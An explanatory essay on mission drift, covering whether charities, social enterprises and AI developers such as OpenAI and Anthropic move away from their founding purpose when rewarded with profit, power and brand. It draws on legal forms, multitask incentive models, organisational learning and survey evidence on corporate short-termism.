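# Mission drift: whether organisations founded to do good turn toward profit, power and brand when those are rewarded

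## What mission drift is and how a claim of it can be tested

Mission drift is a lasting shift in what an organisation does, away from its founding purpose. People mostly use the term for charities and social enterprises, which are founded to serve the public but need money to keep operating. *Anchors Aweigh*, a theoretical article by Grimes, Williams and Zhao, gives an early example from microfinance, which makes very small loans to poor people. In 2011 the Nobel Peace Prize winner Muhammad Yunus accused several microfinance organisations of drifting toward profit and away from the poor. AI developers now face the same charge, especially OpenAI and Anthropic, which say their mission is to benefit humanity but depend on money from investors and customers.

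Definitions of mission drift differ on whether it includes deliberate change. Community Impact Hub's *Mission Drift*, a guide for charities in Western Australia, uses the term only for a slow slide through small, well-meant decisions, as distinct from a deliberate change of mission. The encyclopedia entry *Mission Change in Nonprofit Organizations* treats drift and creep as synonyms for any shift in a nonprofit's fundamental public purpose. The broader definition better suits a question about rewards, because money may lead a board to stop serving the poor either in a single vote or gradually over ten years.

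An organisation's stated mission and its conduct can also change independently. Stated drift is a change in the wording of the mission, while conduct drift is a change in decisions, spending or whom the organisation serves. A hospital can keep its founding charter while closing the ward for people who cannot pay, and a charity can rewrite its mission statement for a new website without changing what it does. OpenAI's changes to the wording of its mission are evidence of stated drift, but they don't show whether its conduct has changed. Grimes and colleagues suggest that researchers collect mission statements over time and check whether the wording changes before or after the conduct.

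Goal displacement is a narrower idea, in which the means to a goal, such as raising money or growing, becomes the goal itself. When the sociologist Robert Merton defined it, he had in mind staff who come to care more about following rules than about what the rules are for. *Change Can Be Good*, Tremblay-Boire's draft paper on Canadian charities, describes two ways money can cause something similar. In administrative drift, fundraising and reporting crowd out the programmes. In programmatic drift, the charity takes on programmes outside its mission because someone will pay for them. Her example is a food bank whose funder encourages it to start career counselling because unemployment brings people to the food bank. The idea is sensible, but it may pull staff away from handing out food.

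### Perceived drift and adaptation

Grimes and colleagues define drift differently, as a gap that outsiders perceive between what an organisation does and its image, meaning what they take to be central and distinctive about it. In their theory, audiences judge whether a change is authentic (true to what the organisation claimed to be) and whether it is responsive (a fitting answer to a changed environment). These judgements are independent, so a change can look both inauthentic and responsive. If leaders visibly coordinate the change, outsiders tend to see it as an intended extension of the mission. A change to the core of the business, such as its main customers, looks more responsive than a peripheral one. Google's moves into robotics and biotechnology had little to do with its mission of organising the world's information, but according to the article, audiences saw them as rational,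 deliberate growth.

Organisations also try to manage the gap, and the article calls this mission work. They may play down a change, defend it as part of the old mission, or restate the mission broadly enough to cover it. If that fails, they change how they govern themselves. Disney worried that films for mature audiences would hurt its family image, so it released them under the Touchstone name, which didn't clash with that image.

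This makes perception a weak measure of conduct. An organisation can drift far before anyone notices if its public relations are skilled, or be accused of drift because it communicates badly, even though it serves the same people as before. *Anchors Aweigh* also illustrates its propositions but does not test them, and Grimes and colleagues leave open whether drift that helps an organisation also helps society.

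Tremblay-Boire objects to the word "drift" because it presumes that change is bad. She contrasts it with mission adaptation, in which a charity adjusts its programmes to a changed environment, or temporarily spends more on administration, in order to serve its purpose better later. She cites a nonprofit hospice that faced a large for-profit competitor, learned from it and came out with a sharper mission. On this view, how much a charity changes matters much less than whether the change serves its purpose, which is hard to judge while the change is still happening. Any drifting organisation can call its change an adaptation, so the claim is useful only if the organisation also names a result that might not happen, such as treating more patients by a set date.

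### The legal forms

The law determines who may take money out of an organisation and who may go to court when it strays from its mission. A nonprofit may earn a surplus but may not distribute it to the people who control it, a rule known as the non-distribution constraint. The rule blocks dividends but leaves room for good salaries, growth and fame. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann based the best-known explanation of nonprofits on this constraint. He argued that when customers cannot judge quality for themselves, they can put more trust in a provider whose managers gain less by cheating them. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025), a post by the law professors Cathy Hwang and Dorothy Lund, says this "contract failure" theory has been influential for five decades. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), however, concludes that nonprofits are not generally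 more trustworthy, and that comparing what nonprofit and for-profit managers would gain from cheating is the wrong method.

An ordinary company works for its shareholders' financial return. In Delaware, where many American companies register, directors may consider other people's interests only to the extent that doing so benefits shareholders, according to the law firm Cooley's note *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026).

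A public benefit corporation (PBC) is also a for-profit company and may pay dividends. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people materially affected by its conduct, and a specific public benefit named in its charter. The duty is hard to enforce, because directors don't owe it to the people who are supposed to benefit, so those people cannot sue. Stockholders can sue only if they hold at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less. A director's informed and disinterested decision meets the duty unless nobody of sound judgment would approve it. The company must report its progress to stockholders at least every two years, but its own board picks the standards, and it need not publish the report.

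The first Delaware ruling on these duties came on 29 July 2026 (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*). A private PBC short of capital took convertible debt from two existing investors, which would lift their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Stockholders sued the committee that had negotiated the deal, and the court dismissed the claims. Directors of an ordinary company must seek the best price when they sell control, but the court held that PBC directors must balance price against the other interests. The form thus lets directors favour the mission over the price but gives outsiders little means of making them do so. Cooley notes that Delaware dropped the supermajority vote for entering or leaving PBC status in 2020, which made the form easier to leave. Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*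 counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that trade on public markets or plan to soon.

People often confuse the PBC with the certified B Corporation, which holds a private certificate from the nonprofit B Lab. B Lab's *What's the difference between a Certified B Corp and a benefit corporation?* explains that becoming a benefit corporation is one way to meet the certificate's legal requirement. Until 2025 a company needed a total of 80 points, so a high score in one area could make up for a low score in another. The new standards set requirements on each of seven topics, according to Pioneers Post's *B Corp launches new standards as 'complete reimagining' of certification of businesses* (2025). From 2026 outside auditors check companies, and a certificate lasts five years with audits in between, according to *Certifying on the New B Lab Standards* (Brown, 2025). A company that lets its certificate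 lapse keeps whatever legal form it had.

A foundation can also control a business by holding enough votes to choose its directors. The CLS Blue Sky Blog post lists Novo Nordisk, IKEA, Carlsberg, Patagonia, Anthropic and OpenAI ("for now") as "nonprofit enterprises", which get their income mainly from operations rather than donations. Anthropic fits loosely, since it is a PBC in which trustees without a financial stake can elect most of the directors. Legal forms can also be combined, as when the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group PBC. Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, argue that shareholder control is not the only way to keep managers in check. A controlling foundation, a trust or a special class of share is a mission safeguard if its job is to hold the organisation to its purpose.

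### Profit, power and brand as rewards

In a company, profit means earnings, a rising share price and the value of the shares that staff hold. In a nonprofit, it means surplus, reserves and executive pay. Accounts and tax filings record much of this. Power is control over what other people do. Researchers can count market share, votes on a board, lobbying expenditure or meetings with officials, but none of these counts includes influence exerted through a phone call. Brand means being known and well thought of. Press mentions, trust surveys, rankings and the extra price customers will pay for the name each measure part of it.

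These rewards reinforce one another. A famous charity raises more money and can spend it on publicity that makes it more famous, so if a study finds drift after a burst of publicity, the donations may be the cause. The rewards are also legitimate means to a mission, so a large income alone is not a sign of drift. Who receives them also matters. A surplus that goes into a clinic's reserve and a bonus that goes to its director both count as profit, but only the bonus gives the director a personal reason to want more.

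### What a claim of drift must show

An invented clinic can illustrate the tests. It opens in 2010 with a charter to give free basic care to uninsured people in its district. In 2016 it starts charging $40 a visit. By 2019 it has a comfortable surplus and a new building, and a local journalist accuses it of abandoning the poor for money.

The journalist first has to establish the original purpose from documents of the time, not from what people now remember. The purpose also has to be definite enough for conduct to contradict it. This charter is definite enough, because charging a fee plainly contradicts the word "free". If the founders had written only "to improve health in the district", hardly anything the clinic did would count as a departure.

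There must also be a change in conduct. The fee is one such change, but whom the clinic treats is more telling. Suppose it provided 10,000 visits in 2015, 8,000 of them to uninsured people, and 14,000 in 2019, 7,000 of them to uninsured people. The uninsured share fell from 80% to 50% and the number of uninsured visits fell by 1,000, so the clinic has drifted by either measure. If the 2019 total were instead 18,000, with 9,000 visits by uninsured people, the share would still have fallen to 50%, but the uninsured would be getting 1,000 more visits than before. The journalist will then cite the share as evidence of drift, and the clinic will cite the number in its defence. The number seems the better measure for this charter, though a careful study would choose its measure before looking at the data. The change also has to last, so a fee that the clinic drops after one bad winter doesn't count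 as drift.

For the change to count as mission drift, a reward must have favoured it. A $40 fee on all 14,000 visits would bring in $560,000 a year, which would seem motive enough if the clinic kept the money. If the county cut the clinic's grant by the same amount, the clinic would gain no money by charging, and the journalist would have to look for some other reward.

A reward must normally come before the change it is said to have caused. If the director's pay has depended on revenue only since 2018, that scheme did not prompt the fee of 2016, though it could explain why the fee later went up. But a board that expects a reward may act before it arrives, and then only minutes and letters can show what the board expected. A survey taken at a single moment cannot establish the order. Tremblay-Boire asked charities whether funders cared only about their short-term requirements. Of the 13 that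 agreed, 8 thought that complying with funders could compromise their mission, compared with 1 of the 14 that disagreed. She points out that the causation might run the other way, since a charity that funders have already pushed away from its mission will think badly of funders.

The hardest thing to show is what would have happened without the reward. Researchers cannot observe the same organisation both with and without it, so they look for organisations that faced a different reward for reasons unconnected with their own plans. A study built on such an outside event is called a natural experiment. In a hypothetical example, 40 free clinics are in counties that let them keep their fees, and another 40 are in counties that subtract fees from the grant. Three years later, 18 clinics in the first group charge their patients, as do 5 in the second, so clinics evidently start charging for other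 reasons too. If the groups were alike to begin with, the chance to keep the money accounts for about 13 of the 18. If counties chose their rule because their clinics were already turning commercial, the comparison would not isolate the rule's effect. Even a good comparison leaves it uncertain whether a particular clinic is among the 13, and few large samples of charities allow a comparison this clean.

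### Rival explanations

The clinic may have changed for reasons other than reward. Charging patients who could pay may have been a sensible way to hire a second nurse to see more of those who could not. That explanation fits the version with 9,000 uninsured visits but not the one with 7,000.

A lack of money can look like mission drift from outside. If the county cut the clinic's grant in 2015 and the clinic had to charge a fee or close, the fee preserved part of the mission. The clinic's behaviour when money returns is more revealing, because a clinic that charged out of need should lower the fee once it has reserves. This one still charges despite having a surplus and a new building, so need may well explain the fee in 2016 but is a poor explanation for it in 2019. Tremblay-Boire warns that charities may keep resources from the mission in good years because they fear the next bad one.

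Alternatively, the people may have changed. Suppose the founder retires in 2015 and is replaced by a manager from a private hospital who has always believed that patients value what they pay for. No reward changed anybody's mind, but it still matters why the board chose her. If it wanted someone who could raise revenue, the reward worked through the appointment. This is called selection, meaning change that comes from which people, projects or organisations get hired, get funded or survive.

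The mission may also never have constrained anyone. Free care cost the clinic nothing while the county paid for every visit, so the fee may only have revealed that the charter had little influence. A researcher can test this by looking for something the organisation gave up for its purpose before the rewards arrived. Resource dependence theory, which explains organisations by their need for outside money and supplies, would predict few such sacrifices. Tremblay-Boire summarises its founders, Pfeffer and Salancik, as holding that organisations will change their goals whenever survival requires it.

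Her own pilot study points somewhat the other way. In 2011 she questioned 52 charities drawn at random from Canada's official directory, leaving out religious ones. Funders had pressed 15 of them to take up a new activity or alter an existing one. Only 3 complied, and one of those later went back to its old structure. Others said they had refused or negotiated a compromise. These are the charities' own accounts, and she concedes that some respondents may have wanted to please her or protect their organisation. A dated record of an offer that a charity turned down, including the sum, would be stronger evidence that its mission was binding.

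## Theories of why rewards would change what an organisation does

Several theories explain how rewards could pull an organisation away from its purpose, and most of them don't require anyone to stop believing in it. The simplest starts from the fact that money is easier to measure than progress on most missions. In *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of his 1975 management article, Kerr (1995) argues that people find out which activities are rewarded and do them, or pretend to, often neglecting everything else. One of his examples is an orphanage, which is supposed to place children with families. Its budget, its staff and its director's prestige all grow with the number of children in its care, so a director who values those things has a reason to make adoption difficult. In 1911, Robert Michels had made much the same argument about socialist party leaders.

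In *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, Boettger and Greer (1994) reply that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals, so rewarding one while hoping for the other, which Kerr calls folly, may be deliberate. A charity whose nurses already care about patients might sensibly reward only fundraising, because nobody would do it otherwise. This defence holds only if rewarding fundraising leaves enough effort for patient care, which depends on how the two kinds of work affect each other.

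### When two kinds of work compete

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. They give the example of teachers whose pay depends on test scores. This rewards them for teaching basic skills, and critics fear they will spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests don't measure.

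A small version of the model fits the invented clinic. Its manager divides her effort between revenue work, r, and mission work, m. She earns b for each unit of revenue work. Mission work earns her nothing, but she values each unit of it at v. Her effort costs her (r² + m²)/2 + k·r·m. The first part of the cost makes each task more tiring the more of it she does. In the second part, k measures how one task affects the difficulty of the other. A positive k means that the tasks compete, for instance because both need her afternoons. A negative k means that doing one makes the other easier, as when the records she sets up for billing also help her to follow up poor patients. She chooses r and m to make this as large as possible:

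b·r + v·m − (r² + m²)/2 − k·r·m

At her best choice, one more unit of either task costs her exactly what it is worth to her, so b = r + k·m and v = m + k·r. Solving the two equations gives

m = (v − k·b)/(1 − k²) and r = (b − k·v)/(1 − k²)

for k between −1 and 1, as long as neither answer is negative. With v = 1, she does the following amounts of mission work:

| | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
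| k = 0.5 (tasks compete) | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| k = 0 (tasks are independent) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| k = −0.5 (tasks help each other) | 1.67 | 2 | 2.67 |

In the top row, the higher bonus raises her revenue work from 0 to 2 and ends her mission work. Her v stays at 1, so she cares about the patients as much as before. (If pay also weakened her concern for them, v would fall and the drift would be worse.) In the middle row, the higher bonus increases her revenue work without harming the mission. The bottom row is the case people have in mind when they argue that revenue serves the mission. In this model, therefore, rewards for revenue cause drift only where the two kinds of work compete.

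Even then, small rewards may have no effect. With k = 0.5, a bonus below 0.5 is too low to make her start any revenue work, so if a study found no drift at charities with modest bonuses, we would still learn little from it about large bonuses.

The model also leaves out what the clinic buys with the money. In the top row, each extra unit of revenue work displaces half a unit of the manager's mission work. If the revenue from that unit pays for nurses who provide more than half a unit of free care, uninsured patients gain even though the manager does less mission work. Researchers therefore have to look at where the surplus goes as well as how managers spend their time.

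Holmstrom and Milgrom mainly study what pay an employer should offer. In their formula, the best bonus for measured work depends on the value of that work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. If a unit of revenue work is worth $1 to the clinic and a unit of mission work is worth $3, then with k = 0.5 every extra $1 of revenue work displaces $1.50 of mission work. The clinic should then pay no bonus, even if it can measure revenue perfectly.

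Their extreme case is a builder who renovates a house. The owner can check whether he finishes on time but not how much care he takes, and the job is worthless to her if he takes none. He doesn't mind whether his effort goes into speed or care, so if she offered any bonus for speed, he would put all his effort into that. A fixed fee is therefore best. The argument assumes that people enjoy work up to a point and so will do some without a bonus. That seems at least as true of charity staff as of builders.

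Employers can also restrict the activities that compete for a worker's attention, or give the measurable tasks to one person and the unmeasurable ones to another. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite fast-food chains as evidence. Franchisees, who own their outlets, keep at least 90% of sales, while managers of company-owned outlets typically get no bonus on sales or profit. The pattern fits the theory, but it shows how companies set pay, not how a given manager would behave if her pay changed. A charity could split the tasks by creating a separate fundraising team, although somebody at the top would still have to divide the budget between fundraising and the charity's other work. Jeremy Stein applied similar reasoning to listed companies, where the visible measure is the share price.

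### Reinforcement without calculation

The manager in the model works out which actions are rewarded, but organisations can also repeat what seemed to work without anyone making that calculation. *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) takes its basic rule from *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (Cyert and March, 1963). An organisation becomes more likely to use a routine when it associates the routine with success in meeting a target, and less likely when it associates it with failure. Routines include procedures, strategies and shared beliefs, and they can outlast the people who began them. Profit and good publicity can reinforce decisions in this way. If a charity's gala raises $300,000 and gets a friendly article in the local paper, the charity becomes more likely to hold another. Levitt and March admit that the theory leaves the underlying process largely unspecified.

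Which decisions an organisation repeats depends largely on what it counts as success. Levitt and March note that groups within an organisation often judge the same outcome against different targets. The finance office may remember the $300,000, while the nurses may remember the four days when the clinic was short of staff. An organisation may also change its measure of success, judging its year by funds raised instead of the number of patients. Reinforcement can then lead to goal displacement, because the charity now repeats the decisions that brought in money.

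Targets also tend to follow past results. Suppose the clinic sets each year's fundraising target halfway between last year's target and last year's result. If it aims for $1 million and raises $1.4 million, its next target is $1.2 million. Raising $1.1 million would then count as a failure, even though it would have beaten the previous year's target, and the staff would look for new sources of income. An organisation that works this way can keep searching for money long after it has enough for its original purpose.

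Income also arrives sooner than most evidence of whether a mission is succeeding. A donation comes within weeks, but it may take ten years to find out whether a health programme prevented illness. March and Levinthal (1993) argue in *The myopia of learning* that learning from experience tends to neglect the long run. In a charity, this would favour whatever brought in money last quarter.

Organisations can also easily learn the wrong lesson. Managers may credit a new policy with a rise in profit that came from a better market, as Argyris and Schon point out. Levitt and March call this superstitious learning. In very good times only an exceptionally bad routine leads to failure, so an organisation becomes committed to whatever it was doing early on. That could entrench a mission as easily as erode it. If a clinic prospered while it kept a free ward, its staff may come to regard the ward as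 part of the reason. Reinforcement therefore explains why conduct becomes fixed better than it explains which conduct that will be. Organisations also copy one another through consultants and staff who change jobs, so one charity's profitable gala can change what other charities do, even if they never earned anything from it.

Airlines provide some evidence about which goal managers put first when profit and safety conflict. After a crash, an airline can replace the model of aircraft involved, but this is expensive. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety* reports that, among airlines with above-average safety records, those with low profits increased their sales of aircraft by 55% after an accident that destroyed a plane, compared with 29% for those with high profits. Bad press about an aircraft also made the less profitable airlines more inclined to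 sell. The researchers infer that managers prioritise whichever goal seems more important for survival, and a struggling airline may not survive another scandal.

The same article notes good evidence, though, that airlines' safety records get worse when margins are low. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines’ profitability and their accident rates* reports a study by Peter Madsen in which accident risk was highest when airlines were very close to their financial targets and fell as they moved away in either direction. One plausible reason is that a small saving matters most to managers when it decides whether they hit the target.

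These findings apply only partly to charities. A crash kills an airline's own customers and can destroy the company, so an airline depends on safety to survive. A clinic that quietly stops treating uninsured patients may lose nothing, since those patients bring in no money and seldom appear in the news.

### Selection

Rewards can also determine who joins an organisation, who rises in it and who leaves. Levitt and March distinguish learning from selection, in which the types of organisation stay the same but some survive more often than others. Of 100 hypothetical clinics, 50 charge fees and 50 are free. Ten years later, 40 of the clinics that charge are still open, but only 20 of the free ones are. No clinic has changed its policy, so none has drifted, but the share that charge has risen from 50% to 67% and patients looking for free care are worse off.

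Selection causes drift within a single organisation. Boards often promote the heads of the programmes that grew fastest, so the senior team gradually fills with people whose programmes attracted money, even if none of them changes their views. Levitt and March add that promotion for good results gives top executives a partly unfounded confidence, so that they overestimate how far they can control the risks their organisation faces. Such executives may also be too sure that they can take commercial money without harming the mission.

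The same process can work in favour of a mission. A charity that pays badly puts off people who mainly want money, and a founder who hires only people who believe in the mission can choose her successor from among them when she retires.

### Dependence on whoever supplies the money

Resource dependence theory, which Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), adds that the source of the reward matters a great deal. A supplier's influence grows with the organisation's need for what it supplies, with the supplier's freedom to decide who gets it and how they use it, and with the lack of alternatives. A charity with ten donors who each give $100,000 a year risks a tenth of its income if it refuses one donor's demand. A charity that receives the same $1 million from a single donor may have to close if it refuses. Staff with rare skills, or the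 only maker of a vital machine, can gain similar influence.

Cornforth (2014), in *Understanding and combating mission drift in social enterprises*, draws on this theory to name high dependence on one provider as a cause of drift. He also names the demands of "competing" institutional environments, which a social enterprise faces when it must satisfy both commercial and charitable expectations. His paper is conceptual and does not estimate how often organisations give in to these pressures. In Tremblay-Boire's small survey, most charities under such pressure said they had resisted it.

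Dependence on a funder can keep an organisation to its mission instead of pulling it toward profit. A donor who pays only for free care would hold a clinic to its charter, and the clinic might drift once it earned enough in fees to do without him. The effect depends on what the funder wants and whether the organisation can refuse.

Cornforth thinks governance mechanisms are important safeguards, but that an organisation may still drift unless its managers also deal with the tension between commercial and social goals. They can put commercial and social activities in separate parts of the organisation, which resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to separate measurable from unmeasurable tasks. Or they can keep the activities together and rely on compromise, careful selection and training of staff, and "selective coupling", in which the organisation adopts some commercial practices and some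 social ones.

### Why some organisations might resist

Economists also have reasons to expect some organisations to keep to their mission. Henry Hansmann's 1980 argument for the nonprofit form applies most clearly to a donor who pays to help strangers far away and cannot see whether the help arrives. In 2001 Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer built on the same idea with a model in which the people who run a nonprofit can enjoy its surplus only as perks, such as a nicer office or shorter hours, which they value less than money.

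A made-up example shows how this protects customers. A clinic's director could save $100 per patient by giving worse care that nobody would detect. If she owned the clinic as an ordinary company, she would keep the $100, but in a nonprofit she could take it only as perks worth $60 to her. If cheating a patient bothered her as much as losing $75, she would cheat in the company but not in the nonprofit. Customers who understand this will pay a nonprofit more, so even a selfish founder may choose to set one up. In the multitask model, the same 40% discount would cut a bonus of 2 to an effective 1.2, which would raise mission work from 0 to 0.53 if k = 0.5 and v = 1.

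This protection weakens as the discount shrinks. If the board pays its director a large salary that rises with the surplus, she is again receiving cash. The nonprofit form also does not reduce the value of fame or influence, which the head of a nonprofit can enjoy as fully as the head of a company. Nonprofits should therefore resist the pull of profit better than that of power and brand. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory*, as noted earlier, rejects this way of comparing what managers gain from cheating.

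Tim Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak (2005) look at staff rather than legal form. In their model, people who share their employer's mission work harder for less money, so organisations benefit from recruiting them and can then offer smaller bonuses. In the multitask example, a manager whose commitment to the mission (v) is 2 still does 1.33 units of mission work when offered a bonus of 2, while a manager with a v of 1 does none. The more committed manager would stop only if the bonus reached 4.

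Committed staff also make drift expensive. If 50 nurses each accept $10,000 a year less than a private hospital would pay because they believe in free care, the clinic stands to lose $500,000 a year by giving up free care. This deters the board only if the nurses would notice the change and could find other jobs. Besley and Ghatak recognise that staff commitment can also make an organisation resist changes that would help its mission. The protection may also weaken if the clinic succeeds and becomes rich enough to match the private hospital's salaries, because it will then attract some nurses who come for the salary, and the average v will fall.

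### How to tell the mechanisms apart

All of these mechanisms could lead a clinic to treat fewer uninsured patients after five good years, but each would leave different evidence. Researchers can use timing to separate calculation from reinforcement. A manager who calculates will change course when the board announces a revenue bonus, before she has earned any of it, and will change back when the board withdraws it. With reinforcement, the change comes after the success, and the new routine may continue after the reward stops.

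Windfalls are an even better test of whether managers calculate or learn by association. Suppose a charity starts a television campaign and a month later receives a large legacy from someone who wrote her will years before. The legacy is no evidence that the campaign worked, so managers who calculate should ignore it when judging the campaign. If the charity expands the campaign anyway, it is probably learning by association.

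Selection would be visible in staff records. Suppose eight of a clinic's ten managers put uninsured patients first in 2015, but only four of ten do in 2020. Five of the original managers remain, and four of them put uninsured patients first in both years. None of the five newcomers do. Turnover accounts for the whole shift, because nobody who stayed changed their mind. It could not explain any of the shift if the same ten managers had been there throughout.

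Resource dependence theory implies that organisations change in the way their funders want. Clinics with one large funder should give in to funders' wishes more often than clinics with the same income from many funders, and a clinic that changes its main funder should change again to suit the new one. Multitask theory implies that neither the number of funders nor a change of funder matters if they all reward the same things.

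A researcher could test the protective theories by comparing organisations that face the same temptation, such as a sudden rise in what private patients will pay. If the nonprofit form protects the mission, free care should fall less in nonprofit clinics than in for-profit ones. If motivated staff protect it, free care should fall least in the clinics whose staff gave up the most pay to work there, whatever the clinic's legal form.

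Real cases will often mix these processes, and Levitt and March concede that separating them can be artificial. A clinic's board may notice that its best year came under a commercially minded manager, hire more people like him, and then offer them bonuses for revenue. If the board later abolished the bonuses, the same people would still be running the clinic.

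## Surveys and market data on firms that watch their share price

Listed companies are a good place to test these theories because one of their main rewards, the share price, is public. A chief executive usually owns shares, earns more when they rise and may lose her job when they fall. Economists have therefore spent decades looking for short-termism, in which managers give up long-run value to improve results that investors will see soon.

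The companies in these studies had no humanitarian mission, so the data can show that managers sacrifice something useful for a reward, but not that a reward makes an organisation abandon the people it exists to serve. The comparison with charities could also mislead in either direction. A charity's staff may resist cuts that a company's staff would accept, but even a greedy owner has a reason to protect research, because it eventually earns the company money, and free care does not offer that reason.

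### Why managers inflate earnings when investors expect it

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, shows that managers may spend too little on customer service, for example, to make this year's profit look better, even when investors price the shares correctly. Many economists had dismissed short-termism because they thought investors would see through such cuts and the share price would not rise.

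In Stein's model, a company's earnings are partly lasting and partly luck. Investors cannot tell the two apart, so they treat a good year as some evidence of good years to come. Managers can raise this year's earnings by "borrowing" from next year's, skipping an investment that would have paid off later, and investors cannot see them do it. Stein has in mind spending that looks like an ordinary cost in the accounts, such as extra staff to look after clients, or low prices that win loyal customers. Investors would notice if managers skipped a new factory.

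Suppose investors expect every company to add $2 million to its earnings in this way. If a manager whose company earned $50 million reported exactly that, investors would subtract the usual $2 million and value the company as if it had earned $48 million. So she inflates too, investors correct for it, and nobody gains. All the companies would be better off if none of them inflated, but investors would then take every report at face value, and any one manager could profit by cheating. Stein compares this to a prisoner's dilemma.

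The size of the distortion depends on two quantities. One is π, the share of her stock that the manager will sell at today's price. The other is α, the amount by which an extra dollar of earnings today raises investors' forecast for each later year. If r is the return that investors require, she will make a hidden investment only if its return is at least h, where

1 + h = (1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + π·α/r)

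The term α/r is the rise in the share price from an extra dollar of earnings. At r = 10%, a forecast that is $1 higher in every future year is worth $10 today, so an α of 0.2 adds $2 to the price. The table gives h for a few values, again with r = 10%:

| | π = 0 | π = 0.05 | π = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 10% | 16% | 22% |
| α = 0.2 | 10% | 27% | 47% |
| α = 0.5 | 10% | 45% | 83% |

A manager who will sell none of her stock makes every investment that returns more than 10%, as shareholders would want. If she will sell a tenth of it and α is 0.2, she turns down hidden investments that return 40%. These numbers only illustrate the formula, and they are large because investors in the model assume a good year's earnings will continue forever.

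Stein also interprets π as the chance of a takeover or the company's need to sell new shares, so a company with plenty of cash faces less pressure. Start-ups should also face less pressure, because their current earnings reveal little about a product that doesn't exist yet, which makes α small. A money manager told Stein that analysts joke about not worrying over a start-up's earnings "until they turn positive". By this reasoning, the pressure on a young company such as Anthropic, which listed in November 2026, would grow as its earnings became a better guide to its future.

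Firms under little pressure on earnings may still be under pressure on something else that investors watch. Aghion and Stein (2008) treat choosing between fast growth and wider profit margins as a multitask problem. In their model, a manager who cares about the share price works on whichever measure the market emphasises. If investors reward growth, she might neglect anything that slows it down.

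Stein describes how the semiconductor maker Analog Devices set up a subsidiary in 1980 to invest in young technology firms, and had put more than $28 million into them by the end of 1984. Until 1985, these firms' losses did not normally appear in Analog's own profits. A new accounting standard changed that, and over the next three years the ventures' expenses averaged 18% of profits. New investment fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986. The accounting change did not make the ventures less promising, so their effect on reported profits may well have contributed to the fall. But Analog's in-house research kept growing even though it also reduced profits, so a wish to protect earnings can't be the whole explanation.

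### What finance executives say they would do

If Stein is right, the most important cuts will be hard to find in company accounts, which is a reason to ask managers directly. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal did this in late 2003 for *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (2005). They emailed a survey to 3,174 members of an association of finance executives and handed out paper copies at a conference in New York. They received answers from 401 companies, a response rate of about 10%, and based most of their results on the 312 they could identify as listed.

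The executives imagined that the quarter was nearly over and earnings looked likely to miss the target. About 80% said their company might cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising or maintenance, and 55% said it might delay a new project even if the delay slightly reduced value. Only 8% said it might change its accounting assumptions. One executive explained that auditors can second-guess an accounting policy but cannot readily challenge an ordinary business decision. The accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom were also recent, so executives may have been less willing to adjust the accounts, or less willing to admit it.

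Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2006), in *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, report a more precise question from the same survey. Executives considered a project that would return 16%, above the company's 12% cost of capital, but would reduce this quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share. Analysts had forecast earnings of $1.90 a share. If the project would lower earnings from $2.00 to $1.90, the executives put the chance of going ahead at 80%. If it would lower them from $1.90 to $1.80, the chance fell to 59%. The project was the same in both cases, so the 21-point difference comes from whether the company would still meet the forecast.

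The chance was lower still, at about 52%, when the company would report only $1.40 without the project. This surprised the researchers, because a company that will miss its target by 50 cents anyway can't hit it by rejecting the project. Executives seem to avoid bad earnings as well as missed targets.

Their explanations fit Stein's model closely. Several executives said every company manages its earnings, so investors assume a healthy one can always find an extra cent or two and take a small miss as a sign of hidden trouble. One compared it to seeing a cockroach and assuming there are hundreds behind the walls. Most executives wanted to meet targets to support the share price, and more than three-quarters agreed that a manager's outside reputation was a motive. Bonuses seemed to matter much less. Executives may be embarrassed to mention their bonuses, but these answers suggest a board could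 not end the pressure just by paying a flat salary.

The private companies' answers don't fit an explanation based on the stock market. Of the 46 that responded, 86% said they might cut discretionary spending and 59% said they might delay a project, about the same as the listed companies. The sample is small, but private companies have targets too, and they were much more concerned than listed ones about breaking the terms of their loans. Software and biotechnology firms were also more willing than other listed companies to cut spending (90% against 79%) and to delay a project (72% against 53%), the reverse of what Stein's argument about research companies would suggest.

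The survey measured what executives said rather than what they did, and it cannot show how much value their companies gave up. Graham and colleagues assert that the total exceeds the losses from the famous frauds, but they did not measure it. One executive told them his company had the money for four very valuable projects but pursued only two, because he feared missing the next few quarters' targets. *Earnings Quality* (Dichev, Graham and colleagues, 2012), a later survey of 169 finance chiefs, put the share of firms that manage their earnings at about 20%. That figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 80%, but it suggests that the 80% shouldn't be read as the share of companies that cut research in a typical quarter.

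### Listed and private companies

Data on actual investment don't depend on what executives are willing to admit. In *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (2015), Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist compared listed and private American companies. Their database covered about 99,000 private firms, according to NYU Stern's *The Cost of Going Public*. Relative to their assets, the listed companies invested roughly half as much as private companies of similar size in the same industry. Their investment also rose less when investment opportunities improved. Both gaps were widest in industries where share prices respond most to earnings news, as Stein's model would predict.

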